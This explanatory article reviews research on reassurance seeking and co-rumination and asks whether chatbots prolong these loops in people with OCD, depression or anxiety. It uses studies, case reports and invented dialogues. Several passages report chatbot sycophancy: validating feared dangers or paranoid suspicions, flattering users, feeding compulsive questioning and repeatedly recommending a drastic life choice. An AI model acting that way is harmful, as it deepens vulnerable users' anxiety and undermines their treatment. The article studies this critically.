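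Applying these findings to reassurance assumes that asking works like checking. Halldorsson and Salkovskis note that researchers have treated asking as a kind of checking that can also pass responsibility to someone else. If so, Tomas's tenth conversation with Ana might blur with the previous nine, leaving him less sure of what she said. But the volunteers checked stoves and light bulbs and did not ask anyone for reassurance. Many of the questions people repeat, such as whether a partner still loves them, also have little to do with memory.

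### Reassurance seeking in depression

A separate line of research, on questions about love and worth, began with the American psychologist James Coyne. In his 1976 theory, which *Hello Darkness, My Old Friend* summarises, depressed people feel guilty and worthless and ask those close to them for reassurance. They get it at first but doubt whether the other person means it, so they ask again, and eventually the other person becomes irritated and rejects them. For example, a woman who worries that her boyfriend is tired of her may ask him about it every night until he does lose interest in her.

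The psychologist Thomas Joiner and his colleagues turned one part of this theory into a measurable trait, excessive reassurance seeking. Their questionnaire asks people how often they seek assurance that those close to them really care, and whether others get fed up with it. *Excessive Reassurance Seeking* (Joiner and Metalsky, 2001) reports six studies, which found that the trait differed from related interpersonal traits and was specific to depression in a sample of patients. Among people who had no depressive symptoms at the start, those who later developed them had already sought more reassurance than the others, so the habit cannot simply have been a result of the symptoms.

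Starr and Davila (2008), in *Excessive reassurance seeking, depression, and interpersonal rejection*, pooled 38 studies with 6,973 participants and found a correlation of .32 between reassurance seeking and depression measured at the same time. This is more than twice what Dong and colleagues found for co-rumination, though it accounts for only about 10% of the differences in depression between people. The correlation was stronger in studies that used questionnaires rather than interviews, and in samples with more women. Wakeling, Stukas and colleagues (2020) again found a moderate link in a meta-analysis of 102 studies, which also covered people's search for negative feedback.

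Evidence for the rejection part of the theory is weaker. Across 16 studies, reassurance seeking correlated at only .14 with rejection by others. The correlation was stronger when the people seeking reassurance reported the rejection than when others did, so some of the reported rejection may reflect how unloved a depressed person feels. Still, *Interpersonal stress generation among young adolescents* cites earlier studies in which reassurance seeking predicted more bad experiences with peers and fewer good ones.

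The theory also predicts that reassurance seeking combined with a loss of support makes people more depressed. This is harder to test, and Haeffel, Voelz and Joiner (2007) pointed out that nobody had done so in the three decades since Coyne's proposal.

### How the two lines of research differ

Research on OCD and health anxiety describes people who ask whether they are in danger or have endangered someone else, while Coyne's theory describes people who ask whether they are worth caring about. This difference affects how much an answer can reassure them. Tomas doubts what happened on the road, and Ana, as an outsider, might know better. But a depressed man who asks his wife whether she still loves him already doubts her sincerity, so he has reason to discount whatever she replies.

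Questionnaires designed for depression can miss reassurance seeking about threats. *Excessive reassurance seeking and anxiety pathology* (Cougle, Fitch and colleagues, 2011) therefore introduced a scale that covers general dangers and other people's judgements. Among students, higher scores went with more symptoms of social anxiety, generalised anxiety disorder and OCD. This held even after the researchers controlled for depression, general anxiousness and difficulty tolerating uncertainty, so reassurance seeking about threats is not just a side effect of depression.

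The theories also differ on how the listener causes harm. In the account based on OCD, answering patiently is harmful because each answer relieves the fear and so encourages another question. In Coyne's account, the listener causes harm by losing patience and turning away. A listener who never got annoyed would avoid the harm Coyne described but could worsen the cycle of relief and repeated questions.

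### What relatives do, and whether it makes OCD worse

If Ana answers Tomas's question every evening, she is doing what clinicians call accommodation, which means taking part in someone's anxious rituals or avoidance. Other examples are checking the stove for someone, buying extra soap for a person who washes compulsively, and changing the family's routines so that nothing triggers an obsession. *Clinical significance of family accommodation and parental psychological distress* notes that families do these things to reduce the patient's distress and the time spent on rituals. More than 90% of parents of children with OCD report at least some accommodation.

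Researchers usually measure family accommodation with the Family Accommodation Scale, which has versions for relatives and patients and asks how often each accommodating behaviour happens. One of the behaviours is reassurance, and in *A cross-sectional study of insight and family accommodation in pediatric obsessive-compulsive disorder*, 19 of 35 parents gave it one of the two highest scores. Accommodation is also common in the families of adults, where spouses and children provide it too. In *The Relationship Between Family Accommodation and Anxiety Sensitivity in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, which covered 81 adult patients, the accommodating relative was a spouse for 40, a parent for 25 and the patient's own child for 12.

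Patients with OCD tend to have more severe symptoms when their families accommodate the disorder more. *Social Support and Symptom Severity Among Patients With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* reviewed 17 studies, and all but one found a significant link, though its strength varied widely. In one study, relatives' participation in rituals correlated at .52 with obsessions and .54 with compulsions. In another, total accommodation correlated at only .21 with obsessions and had no significant link with compulsions.

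Accommodation is also associated with a poorer response to treatment, according to Kuru, Çelik Erden and colleagues (2023) in *Characteristics and predictors of family accommodation in Turkish individuals with obsessive-compulsive disorder*. Halldorsson and Salkovskis describe this evidence more cautiously, writing that what relatives do "may impact on treatment outcomes".

Most of these correlations come from measurements at a single point in time, so they cannot show whether accommodation or severe symptoms came first. Accommodation could make OCD worse by rewarding each question with relief, as the theory predicts. But severe OCD also puts more pressure on relatives, since a patient who asks 30 times a day gives his wife more chances to answer than one who asks twice. Both could be true, with severe symptoms leading to more accommodation, which then maintains the symptoms. Treatment studies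 have a similar problem, because families may accommodate most when the illness would have been hard to treat anyway. Better evidence would come from getting relatives to accommodate less, as some treatments attempt, and seeing whether patients improve.

Relatives have understandable reasons to keep answering. Patients with OCD told Halldorsson and Salkovskis that they felt angry, frustrated or abandoned when someone withheld reassurance. Answering brings both people relief, which can reinforce the helper's behaviour as well as the patient's. If Ana says "No, you didn't hit anyone", Tomas calms down and she can finish cooking dinner.

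But even supportive people can become frustrated or angry when asked a question they have already answered, says Judith Laposa, a clinical psychologist quoted in Psyche's *What to do when your urge for reassurance has gone too far*. Half of the patients in the interviews said that their questions frustrated others. Just as many felt that seeking reassurance had strengthened their relationships, much as co-rumination brings friends closer.

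### Search engines and forums

Before chatbots, people could already seek reassurance without tiring a relative, by typing a symptom into a search engine as often as they liked. Researchers call repeated, distressing health searches cyberchondria, though it is not an official diagnosis. *The Doctor Is In(ternet)* describes it as compulsive searching, usually for reassurance, that people do more and more even though it leaves them more anxious.

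*Rumination as a Mediator Between Intolerance of Uncertainty and Online Health Anxiety* cites a pooled correlation of .63 between cyberchondria and health anxiety. The correlation is strong, but the definition of cyberchondria includes increased distress or health anxiety, so the two are bound to overlap. The correlation also doesn't show whether searching makes people anxious or anxious people search more. At the start of *Conceptualizations of Cyberchondria and Relations to the Anxiety Spectrum*, a review of 25 studies, Schenkel, Jungmann and colleagues (2021) noted that little was known about exactly how cyberchondria works.

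Ana gives one answer, and she wants it to be comforting. A search for "headache" instead turns up dozens of pages, some about dehydration and some about brain tumours, so it can easily raise the fear it was meant to settle.

On forums, people can get a personal answer from strangers. *Analyzing the Contents of a Large, Public Online Peer Support Forum* (Sun, Pittenger and Ching, 2025) covers 132 posts and 739 comments that appeared within 24 hours in August 2023 on r/OCD, a Reddit forum with over 180,000 users. Many people described a symptom and asked whether it was really OCD or whether anyone else had it. Some already had a diagnosis and seemed to know the answer. Other users usually replied that it was OCD and often added a similar experience of their own.

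The researchers thought much of this was probably reassurance seeking, but they could not tell from a single post whether someone wanted reassurance, company or both. A user who asks the same thing every week under slightly different titles may get kind replies each time from people who haven't seen the earlier posts, whereas Ana would remember that Tomas asked yesterday.

Many other online services can serve the same purpose. Jordan Karr, a psychologist who treats OCD, lists checking a loved one's location on a phone to make sure they are still alive, and watching for read receipts to judge whether a friendship is intact. Rereading articles about OCD can also become part of a compulsion. Hovhannisyan, in *Online Reassurance Seeking*, mentions people who do this to make sure their thoughts are symptoms and not real desires.

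Shame seems to influence where people seek reassurance. According to Karr, 2022 research by Parsons and Alden suggested that people may seek it online as often as from other people. Hovhannisyan adds that people in that research often turned to the internet when their intrusive thoughts were taboo, such as sexual or violent ones. In a 2025 follow-up on people's motives, Parsons and colleagues found that those who wanted emotional support were more likely to ask another person, while those who felt ashamed or feared judgement were more likely to go online. People with OCD reported shame more often. Some participants said that using online sources also spared them the guilt of repeatedly confessing to the same people.

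These findings rely on self-reported motives, and they don't show that online reassurance is worse than the ordinary kind. They do suggest that people take many questions to the internet that they can't bring themselves to ask at home. Tomas can tell Ana about a bump in the road, but a new father who has an unwanted thought about harming his baby may not dare to tell anyone. If he searches for an answer online, nobody will know that he also searched the night before.

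## What changes when the listener is a chatbot

Tomas could also ask a chatbot whether he hit someone. It would reply to his own account of the bump, as Ana would, whereas a search engine would give him pages about hit-and-run accidents. It would also be available at two in the morning and answer the tenth question as readily as the first, as a search engine would. Before chatbots, people could rarely get replies to their own account at any hour and as often as they asked.

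In *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (2026), Zaboski, Sugino and King, who work in psychiatry at Yale, give the most detailed account of why this combination might be harmful. Their account is theoretical, with no new data, and starts from what makes OCD treatment work.

### Why treatment needs some discomfort

In exposure and response prevention, the standard psychological treatment for OCD, a person faces a feared situation and refrains from the compulsion. Tomas might drive over the same crossing at dusk and then not turn back, inspect the car or ask Ana about it. Psychologists used to explain the benefit mainly by habituation, meaning that fear wears off with repeated exposure. Many now prefer inhibitory learning, the theory that Tomas keeps the association between a bump and a body in the road but learns a second one, between a bump and nothing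 happening, which suppresses the first.

He learns it from the difference between what he expects and what happens. Suppose he predicts that if he doesn't check, the night will be unbearable and the police will be at the door by morning. He doesn't check. The night is unpleasant but bearable, and no police come. If Ana tells him at 9 p.m. that he hit nobody, he never tests the prediction.

Zaboski and colleagues use the term "therapeutic friction" for the discomfort, delay and uncertainty that this learning requires. They see friction as a property of the patient's surroundings, separate from the patient's ability to tolerate doubt. Someone who tolerates doubt well and has a good treatment plan can still fail to learn if he gets an immediate answer to every question.

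How much friction remains depends on how fast the answers come, how completely they settle the doubt, how closely they fit the particular fear, how hard they are to get, and how many times the person can ask before the source refuses. Researchers could measure most of these, for example by timing replies and counting hedging words and returns to the same worry.

A person can remove friction in the same way a chatbot does, as when a mother answers instantly, firmly and without limit. But more friction is not always better, since a patient whose questions all went unanswered would not be well served.

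### Three ways a chatbot could interfere

The first change is in how certain the listener sounds. Ana knows little about car accidents, hesitates, and answers once or twice. A chatbot draws on an enormous body of text and often shows no hesitation. Tomas can also rephrase his question or regenerate the reply until it matches his doubt exactly. Zaboski and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may be a supernormal stimulus for people who want reassurance. A supernormal stimulus is an exaggerated version of a natural trigger. Herring gull chicks, for example, peck at a parent's beak, but they peck harder at an oversized painted one.

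The second is sycophancy. Suppose a patient asks whether he could have caught HIV from a door handle. A skilled therapist would look for ways to let experience contradict the fear. A sycophantic model may confirm it by treating the door handle as a risk worth assessing and listing very unlikely ways it could happen, while adding soothing words.

The third change is that accommodation loses its usual limits. Relatives can refuse or negotiate, and a therapist can ask Ana to stop answering as part of the treatment. A chatbot does not reliably recognise that a question may be part of a disorder, and a therapist cannot enlist its help in the same way, although this varies between products and settings.

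In the first explanation, the chatbot removes too much doubt, while in the second it leaves open the possibility of danger. Both could keep a loop going, the first through relief and the second through fresh worry, but a developer who fixed one could make the other worse. For example, a model trained to sound less certain might list unlikely dangers more often.

The argument is strongest for OCD and weaker for related disorders. People with body dysmorphic disorder, who are preoccupied with flaws in their appearance, can upload photographs to a chatbot and ask for comparisons as often as they like. People who hoard can get more reasons from it to put off throwing things away. People who compulsively pull their hair or pick their skin get relief mainly from the act itself, so a chatbot has less to offer them.

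### Six turns about a drive home

Suppose Tomas asks a chatbot instead of Ana. The conversation is invented and has six turns, three of his and three of the chatbot's.

Tomas describes the bump and asks whether he could have hit someone. The chatbot replies within seconds that this is very unlikely, because drivers nearly always notice hitting a person, and that a small bump near a crossing sounds like a pothole. His fear drops. The reply is firm and specific to his situation, and it ends his uncertainty before he can find out whether he could have tolerated it. It would probably be a good answer for a driver without OCD and settle the question, but for Tomas it completes one round of the reassurance loop and makes him more likely to ask again.

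Ten minutes later, he writes that the radio was on. The chatbot answers that he would have felt the impact even with music playing, and that he could look at the bumper and check the local news for peace of mind. This reply extends the reassurance to cover the new doubt. The advice is ordinary, but it gives him two more things to check.

Tomas goes out with a torch, finds a scratch he doesn't remember, and asks whether a bicycle could have caused it. The chatbot replies that such scratches usually come from car parks, that light contact with a bicycle could occasionally leave a similar mark, and that he can call the police if he is still worried. This reply treats the accident as something to investigate. He now has more to doubt than before, and he will probably keep thinking about the word "occasionally".

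Any one of these replies would seem mostly fine on its own. The problem develops over the conversation, so people who rate single answers, as in the classic training procedure, could easily miss it.

A chatbot lacks some of what Ana offers, however. Tomas may not feel that it can share the responsibility with him, as Ana does, and it has no face for him to search for signs of doubt. All 20 patients interviewed by Halldorsson and Salkovskis also tried to reassure themselves, and they found this less effective than reassurance from someone else. It is not known whether a chatbot's answer feels to such patients like another person's judgement or more like their own. If it feels like their own, it might relieve them less than another person's answer does.

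### The cost of asking

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates why it might matter that a chatbot never gets irritated. Suppose a person keeps asking for reassurance as long as the urge to ask is stronger than the discomfort of asking. Discomfort here covers everything that makes asking unpleasant, such as embarrassment, guilt and the other person's irritation. One patient told Halldorsson and Salkovskis that she felt embarrassed while asking, and another that she felt guilty and weak.

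Suppose the urge starts at 10 points and falls by one with each round, because urges fade with time. Ana becomes more impatient with each question, so Tomas's reluctance to ask her is 2 points for the first question, 4 for the second, 6 for the third, and so on. His reluctance to ask a chatbot is always half a point, because typing takes some effort.

| Question | Urge to ask | Cost of asking Ana | Cost of asking a chatbot |
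|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2nd | 9 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 3rd | 8 | 6 | 0.5 |
| 4th | 7 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 10th | 1 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 11th | 0 | 22 | 0.5 |

Tomas asks Ana three times, then stops because his reluctance to ask again exceeds his urge. He asks the chatbot ten times. If each round of relief instead restores the urge to 10, he stops after asking Ana four times, but he keeps asking the chatbot until something else stops him, such as falling asleep.

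The same reasoning applies to rumination. A woman quoted in Well+Good's *Why Does It Feel So Good to Vent to ChatGPT?* still talks to her friends about her relationship but often prefers the chatbot. She says, "I can vent about the same thing as much as I want to", without anyone telling her to get over it.

Friends seem to have limited patience for co-rumination. In *A Closer Look at Co-Rumination*, Tompkins, Hockett and colleagues (2011) studied 146 pupils at an American high school. Those who co-ruminated more reported having fewer friends, and their teachers rated them as less accepted by other pupils. The paper also cites research by Starr and Davila in which co-rumination predicted having fewer friends a year later. Tompkins and colleagues suggest that friends may withdraw from someone who co-ruminates, or that only the friends most similar to that person may remain. Neither study measured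 whether friends' impatience makes people stop co-ruminating.

Other people's frustration and refusals may not do much to limit reassurance seeking. Some of Halldorsson and Salkovskis's patients asked every day even though they knew that it frustrated others. If one helper refuses, the person can turn to another who may still be patient, and the refusal itself can increase the urge to ask by making the person more frightened.

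Not all of the burden of asking a person for reassurance is useful. Some of it is Ana's misery and the strain on her marriage, which a chatbot would spare the couple. And the new father who is too ashamed to tell anyone about his unwanted thought may find asking a person so hard that he never does it.

### How researchers could test the theory

Zaboski and colleagues turn their argument into six predictions and specify what result would count against each. They compare episodes of reassurance, in which someone asks a question to get rid of doubt and receives a reply.

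| Prediction | Possible test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The urge to ask returns sooner after reassurance from a chatbot than from a person | Question people repeatedly in daily life and compare similar episodes within the same person | The urge takes just as long to return, or longer |
| Speed, certainty, fit and repeatability cause the effect, regardless of who or what answers | Vary these properties separately while keeping the source the same | Varying them makes no graded difference, or the source still matters when they are equal |
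| Sycophantic replies weaken the contrast between what patients expect and what happens | During an exposure exercise, insert a validating or a noncommittal reply between the prediction and the outcome | Patients revise their fears equally after both replies |
| Reducing reassurance from chatbots helps as much as reducing family accommodation | Randomly assign some patients in standard treatment to extra help with this | The extra help brings no further benefit |
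| Chatbot use explains some differences in treatment results that patients' adherence does not | Follow patients each week during treatment | No association remains after adjustment for adherence |
| What someone uses a chatbot for predicts treatment results better than how much they use it | Compare counts of questions and hours with clinicians' ratings | The counts predict the results equally well or better |

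The fifth prediction also matters for treatment research. If patients in a trial secretly consult a chatbot after each exposure exercise, an effective treatment could appear not to work. For the sixth prediction, Zaboski and colleagues are developing a 20- to 30-minute interview. It covers how far patients rely on a chatbot for emotional support, use it for reassurance and checking, believe it has a mind, trust its answers, and have given up other things for it. They are still testing whether the interview measures these reliably.

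The second prediction is the most informative because it separates the properties of an answer from the fact that a machine gave it. The first is harder to interpret because it could fail even if Tomas had not learned to do without an answer. A firmer, better-fitting answer than Ana's might keep doubt away for longer.

*Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality* points out that language models can give different answers to identical questions, which is another possible reason for doubt to return sooner. Someone who asks about a headache twice to be sure may get two different explanations and worry about both. The article suggests that rapid, fluent and sometimes contradictory answers to health searches could prolong uncertainty, but it adds that nobody has established that generative AI causes cyberchondria.

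Zaboski and colleagues also acknowledge that no study has yet tested whether reassurance from a chatbot weakens the learning that exposure produces. They infer that it does because a chatbot seems to play the same role as an accommodating relative. The evidence about relatives is mostly correlational, so the inference rests on a link that researchers have only partly established.

### The Oxford account of shared beliefs

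In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) propose a different kind of loop, in which the chatbot strengthens a person's beliefs. The title comes from a psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. Two of the researchers work in British mental health clinics and have seen what they consider similar dynamics in patients with emerging psychosis and mania. They acknowledge that such reports cannot easily show what caused what.

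Dohnány and colleagues describe someone who suspects his coworkers of plotting against him and mentions this to a chatbot, which tends to validate the suspicion. He takes the reply as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider, so he states his suspicion more firmly in his next message. This in turn makes the chatbot's replies more suspicious. They compare the result to a "single-person echo chamber", where the user mistakes an amplified version of his own interpretation for an independent view.

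To see whether this can happen, they simulated 300 conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. One copy played an employee with varying levels of paranoia whose team had not invited them to lunch. The other played a chatbot with one of six personalities, ranging from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. A third copy rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10. More paranoia in one side's message predicted more in the other side's next message, with a coefficient of 0.45 from user to chatbot and 0.37 from chatbot to user.

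The results show that text from one copy of a language model can draw more paranoid text from another, but some of the chatbot personalities were instructed to reinforce paranoia. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users, such as the employee in this test, reveal little about how people think. They also call many aspects of their proposal speculative and say they don't know how common such amplification is. Three of the nine authors work at Microsoft AI or Google DeepMind, which they disclose.

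Both theories involve sycophancy, but they lead to different advice. In the Oxford account, the chatbot does harm by agreeing with a false belief, so disagreeing should help. In the theory about OCD, disagreement can be what the person wants. "No, you didn't hit anyone" contradicts Tomas's fear, is almost certainly true, and still keeps the loop going. The loop can also continue without him becoming more convinced of anything. One patient told Halldorsson and Salkovskis that she really needed to ask her question even though she sometimes thought she knew it was OCD.

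### A conversation about a breakup

Rumination falls between the two theories. It is usually not delusional, but a person's interpretation of events can become bleaker as the conversation continues. In another invented example, Daniel writes that Sofia left him in April and he still doesn't understand why. The chatbot says that this sounds painful, suggests that she may have felt overwhelmed or been pulling away for some time, and asks whether he noticed any changes beforehand. The sympathy may comfort him, but the possible explanations give him more to think about, and the question prompts him to search his memories for signs.

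Daniel remembers that she was quiet on a trip in February. The chatbot replies that her silence could have been an early sign and that it makes sense that he keeps returning to it, and suggests that he could think about what he needed from her at the time. That weekend is now part of the explanation, though neither Daniel nor the chatbot can check whether her silence was a sign of anything. He could go through every month of the relationship in the same way.

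Tomas wants a yes or no, and the answer he gets satisfies him for a few minutes. Daniel gets an analysis that is never complete, which may bring him no relief at all or may make him feel that he is finally getting somewhere. How easy it is to ask matters here too, but a chatbot that ends its replies with a question also makes it easier to go on, because Daniel doesn't have to think of a new reason to write.

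*An observational study of co-rumination in adolescent friendships* (2014) examined conversations between 314 pairs of friends. When one friend talked about a problem, the other typically responded with questions and supportive statements, which led to more talk about it. Chatbots easily produce both kinds of response, so they may prolong such talk in a similar way.

### Can a chatbot co-ruminate?

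*Problem Talk in Adolescence* quotes Rose's definition of co-rumination as "excessively discussing personal problems within a dyadic relationship". Daniel's chatbot clearly helps him rehash the breakup and speculate about it at length. It also encourages him to continue, and it can produce any number of sentences about how much a breakup hurts.

Co-ruminating friends have a relationship and encourage each other to talk about their troubles. Daniel can't encourage the chatbot in this way, because in an ordinary conversation it has no troubles to share, though it can produce some if a user asks. *Researchers put ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok on the therapist's couch* (Dolan, 2026) reports that when researchers treated the models as therapy clients, they described their training as a chaotic childhood and their safety training as parental punishment. Writing such stories in that role is different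 from having troubles and wanting to talk about them.

Under Rose's definition, two people can co-ruminate even if only one of them has a problem. In the experiment by Tudder and colleagues, only one friend in each pair described a problem, and the pairs still co-ruminated. Whether the listener also becomes absorbed in that problem matters more than whether they have one of their own.

In the laboratory study *It Takes Two to Co-ruminate* (DiGiovanni, Peters and colleagues, 2025), friends who got stuck together found each other more responsive and saw the problem as more solved. When only the friend with the problem got stuck, that friend still saw it as more solved, but the other benefits were missing. Simply Psychology's *Why Venting Together Works* calls this one-sided pattern "unidirectional social rumination". It also reports that getting stuck together was not associated with a worse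 mood right after the talk.

Talking to a chatbot could resemble either. The chatbot has no stake in the breakup, so in one sense only Daniel can get stuck. But its replies dwell on the details as much as the most devoted friend's would, and a user may respond to them as if someone else were stuck too. DiGiovanni and colleagues studied only people, so their results cannot show which comparison is better.

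A chatbot is most likely to fall short on the relationship benefits of co-rumination. In a sample representative of British adults, *Investigating links between co-rumination and personality, social functioning, and emotional well-being* found that people who co-ruminated more had less distress in their relationships. Daniel can't become closer to a friend by talking to a chatbot instead. PsyPost's *AI-assisted venting can boost psychological well-being, study suggests* describes research in which venting to a chatbot reduced anger and frustration but did not make people feel more supported or less lonely. If this is typical, users might experience the harms of co-rumination without its main benefit, although they wouldn't pass their low mood on to a friend.

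The harms may also depend on which features are present. In the 2014 observations, only dwelling on negative feelings was associated with symptoms of depression and anxiety. Discussing problems at length, rehashing them, speculating and encouraging each other were associated with better friendships. These are correlations among adolescents, but they suggest that a chatbot that speculates with Daniel about February could be less of a problem than one that keeps returning to how hurt he must feel.

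Some researchers already apply the word "co-rumination" to chatbots. Steenstra and colleagues describe simulated therapy sessions in which an AI "co-ruminated" by arguing at length about a patient's metaphor of depression as a flooded mine. They use the word loosely, since the two were closer to debating than commiserating. The word fairly describes what Daniel and the chatbot write to each other, but the evidence doesn't establish that it describes what happens between them, or that the effects are the same as between friends.

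### Why a chatbot might do less harm than a relative

Worried relatives are not an especially high standard to compare a chatbot against. Ana may be frightened herself, or she may say whatever lets her get back to cooking dinner. Relatives also accommodate in ways a chatbot can't, such as buying extra soap or getting up to check the stove. A chatbot also won't get irritated and turn away, as the listener does in Coyne's theory of depression.

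Some users say that besides offering sympathy and certainty, chatbots can help them see an event differently. Rimé found that people usually need to do this to get over an event. *A Conditional Companion* (2026) reports interviews with people with mental health disorders, who used language models to break anxious spirals into manageable steps and find other ways of looking at them. One said that ChatGPT gave "multiple points of why I shouldn't stress", and another said that it asked whether they had spoken to anyone else. The researchers compare this to cognitive restructuring, in which therapists help people notice and change unhelpful thoughts.

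But a list of reasons not to worry can also be reassurance. Reading it once and then going to bed is different from asking for a new list every hour. The interviewees described what helped them, but their accounts don't show whether they read a list once or kept asking for more, or whether the relief lasted.

Zaboski and colleagues accept part of the opposing case. By their reasoning, a model that hedges leaves more doubt in place and should interfere less with treatment. They also think chatbots' availability and patience could be useful, for instance if a patient wants to rehearse what to do when the urge to check arises between sessions.

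Hedging could still increase reassurance seeking at first, because people with OCD tend to ask more insistently when an answer doesn't seem certain enough. If the chatbot had told Tomas only that it couldn't know what happened on the road, he might have asked five more times that evening, or gone to wake Ana. Over several weeks, he might also have learned that he could live without knowing. A researcher who counted only that evening's questions would conclude that hedging had made him worse.

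Any verdict also applies only to a particular product at a particular time. Companies change their models without notice, so a trial may end with a different model from the one it began with. Even two patients who use the same app in the same month may get quite different answers, because one has a newer version or has told the chatbot how to respond. Zaboski and colleagues therefore want researchers to record which product and version each person used, and whether it changed during the study.

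## What studies of real users show

Researchers have described loops with chatbots in detail only in small studies without comparison groups. Others have surveyed or tested hundreds or thousands of people, but mostly measured depression, loneliness or dependence on AI. Hardly anyone has recorded whether users keep returning to the same worry, or whether the chatbot's replies affect how often they do.

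### A patient who turned to ChatGPT whenever she was unsure

The fullest account of one person's loop is a Canadian case report, *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026). It describes a woman in her mid-twenties, whom it calls Hailey. Medication and therapy kept her generalised anxiety disorder and depression fairly well under control. She had long mistrusted her own judgement and often asked other people for reassurance.

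In the summer of 2024, Hailey's boss recommended AI for writing to customers. Over the next two years, she began turning to ChatGPT whenever she felt uncertain. While she was applying to graduate school or going through a breakup, she used it several times a day. In calmer periods, she could go for days without it. She didn't use it to choose gifts or plan a birthday party, because she trusted her own judgement in those matters.

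One user asked ChatGPT many questions it did not have the information to answer. She uploaded screenshots of a text conversation and asked whether a new partner was losing interest. She asked whether she and her ex-boyfriend would get back together, and whether she should have heard from graduate schools by now. When she wrote an email, she asked "Does this read as aggressive?", then revised it and asked "How about now?" Asking for predictions about her applications made her more distressed, but she found it hard to stop.

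Hailey knew that chatbots tend to flatter their users, and she tried to prevent it. She told ChatGPT not to "sugarcoat" its answers and added, "Tell me straight up." Then she asked, "Are you just saying that?" Some replies began with a warning that they would be hard to read, which made them more credible to her. Even so, she kept asking ChatGPT to confirm that it wasn't just trying to please her.

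Hailey first wanted to know whether her partner was losing interest, but her attempts to stop ChatGPT's flattery also made her doubt whether its answer was sincere. Coyne described the same doubt in depressed people who seek reassurance from those close to them. A blunter tone could not settle this, because a model can produce blunt sentences as easily as kind ones and Hailey had no way to check either. A less flattering chatbot might therefore not have ended her loop, though Armstrong didn't test one.

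Hailey eventually told her therapist she was worried about becoming dependent on ChatGPT. She used to be able to write an essay in a few hours after a night out, but now she would "just stare at the screen". When they discussed whether she had lost her ability or confidence, she decided it was mostly confidence.

Armstrong relied on clinical observation and what Hailey reported, without using standard questionnaires. The case shows that someone can bring a habit of seeking reassurance to a chatbot and continue it there for a long time. Armstrong thinks ChatGPT probably reinforced Hailey's anxiety, because friends would have grown tired or noticed that their answers weren't helping, but acknowledges that the case can't establish this. Hailey sought reassurance before she used AI, and nobody knows how often she would have asked her friends about the same breakup.

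### What people with OCD write on Reddit

Barkhuff (2026), in *Reassurance Robots*, analysed 100 posts about AI from a popular Reddit forum for people with OCD. In 35 of them, people described obsessions about AI. Some feared that it would destroy the world, and others feared that a teacher would wrongly accuse them of using it to cheat. Compulsions that people carried out with AI appeared in 31 posts, mainly asking for reassurance, confessing, or having it make decisions. Other topics appeared in 38 posts, including warnings to others not to use ChatGPT for reassurance. A few posts belonged to more than one group.

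Many people who sought reassurance from a chatbot knew it was a compulsion and asked other users how to stop. One person found ChatGPT harder to resist than a search engine because it would go into the specifics of any worry. Another, who had not opened a chatbot, was drawn into new obsessions by the AI answers that now appear above search results.

Some people had replaced a human helper with ChatGPT. One asked it for decisions because they would otherwise have kept asking their parents. Another had started sending it the thoughts they used to send friends, and suspected that the friends mistook this for improvement. If this is common, it could mislead clinicians who ask relatives how often they give reassurance, because the relatives would report fewer questions even if the patient was asking just as many overall.

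Other posts were favourable. One person wrote that reassurance from AI always got them out of a spiral. Another wrote that confessing to ChatGPT had helped a lot, although they later panicked about who might read the conversations. These posts are evidence of relief, which the theory of reassurance seeking also predicts, but they don't show how soon the next spiral began. ChatGPT refused to keep reassuring one user, while another reported that AI had encouraged their compulsions.

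According to the paper, Barkhuff collected the posts in January 2025, but 60 of them are from 2025 and 7 are from 2026, so the correct date is probably January 2026. That date suggests that most of the posts are about chatbots as they were in 2025.

The 31 posts about compulsions can't be used to estimate how many people with OCD use chatbots in this way, because Barkhuff searched for posts that mentioned AI and took those that Reddit ranked as most relevant. Someone who asked a chatbot one question and was satisfied would have little reason to post about it. Barkhuff, who has personal experience of OCD, categorised the posts alone and reworded all quotations to protect the writers' privacy. Barkhuff concludes that today's chatbots harm people with OCD, but the posts show only that some people with OCD believe chatbots harm them and that others disagree.

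### What therapists and users report

The New York Times interviewed more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists about patients who use chatbots. Some described benefits, but many had seen patients become more isolated or anxious. These reports make it less likely that Hailey is a rare exception, but they can't show how common the problem is, because clinicians mainly meet people who are unwell and may remember the worst cases best. Clinicians also rely on what patients tell them, and most patients in the Belgian survey by Bernaerts and colleagues had not told their therapist about using a chatbot.

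Prospect's first-person account *Why I should never have used ChatGPT as an OCD therapist* (2025) shows how someone can slip into a loop despite knowing the risks. The writer has OCD, and their therapist had retired. After several difficult weeks, they had a panic attack, asked ChatGPT for advice, and calmed down. They then began turning to it repeatedly. When they asked why they were struggling with low mood, it replied with sympathy and a question about the last week or two, and an hour-long conversation followed.

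The writer knew that seeking reassurance online was a compulsion but decided they were expert enough to use ChatGPT safely. They stopped only after it had repeatedly recommended a drastic life choice they didn't want to make, which sent them into a meltdown. They later concluded that ChatGPT had enabled their rumination. But their low mood and panic had started before they used it, so they may have been getting worse anyway. The account is more useful for its description of how a question from ChatGPT gave the writer a reason to continue the conversations.

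The interviews in *A Conditional Companion* give a more favourable picture of similar habits. Of the 20 British participants, 16 used a chatbot for their mental health at least once a day. The only participant who reported an OCD diagnosis valued getting "multiple points of why I shouldn't stress". While his father was being treated for cancer, he asked ChatGPT every day how to stop worrying, because he did not want to burden his father. Another man liked being able to reject a chatbot's advice and ask for something else: "So that's not the advice I need. tell me another."

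A therapist might recognise reassurance seeking in both habits, but the men described them as helpful, and they may be right. The researchers compare the chatbots' step-by-step answers to techniques from therapy, but also warn that endlessly dissecting a thought can leave a person more caught up in it. One woman's experience fits neither view. She said she never felt more positive after a conversation, just "neutral".

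The researchers recruited people who were currently using a chatbot for support, so someone who had given up on chatbots, like the writer in Prospect, would not have qualified. The interviews are good evidence that some people feel a chatbot breaks their spirals, but they leave out many of those for whom it failed. The researchers also did not observe any conversations or check whether the same worries returned.

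### Anxious people use chatbots more

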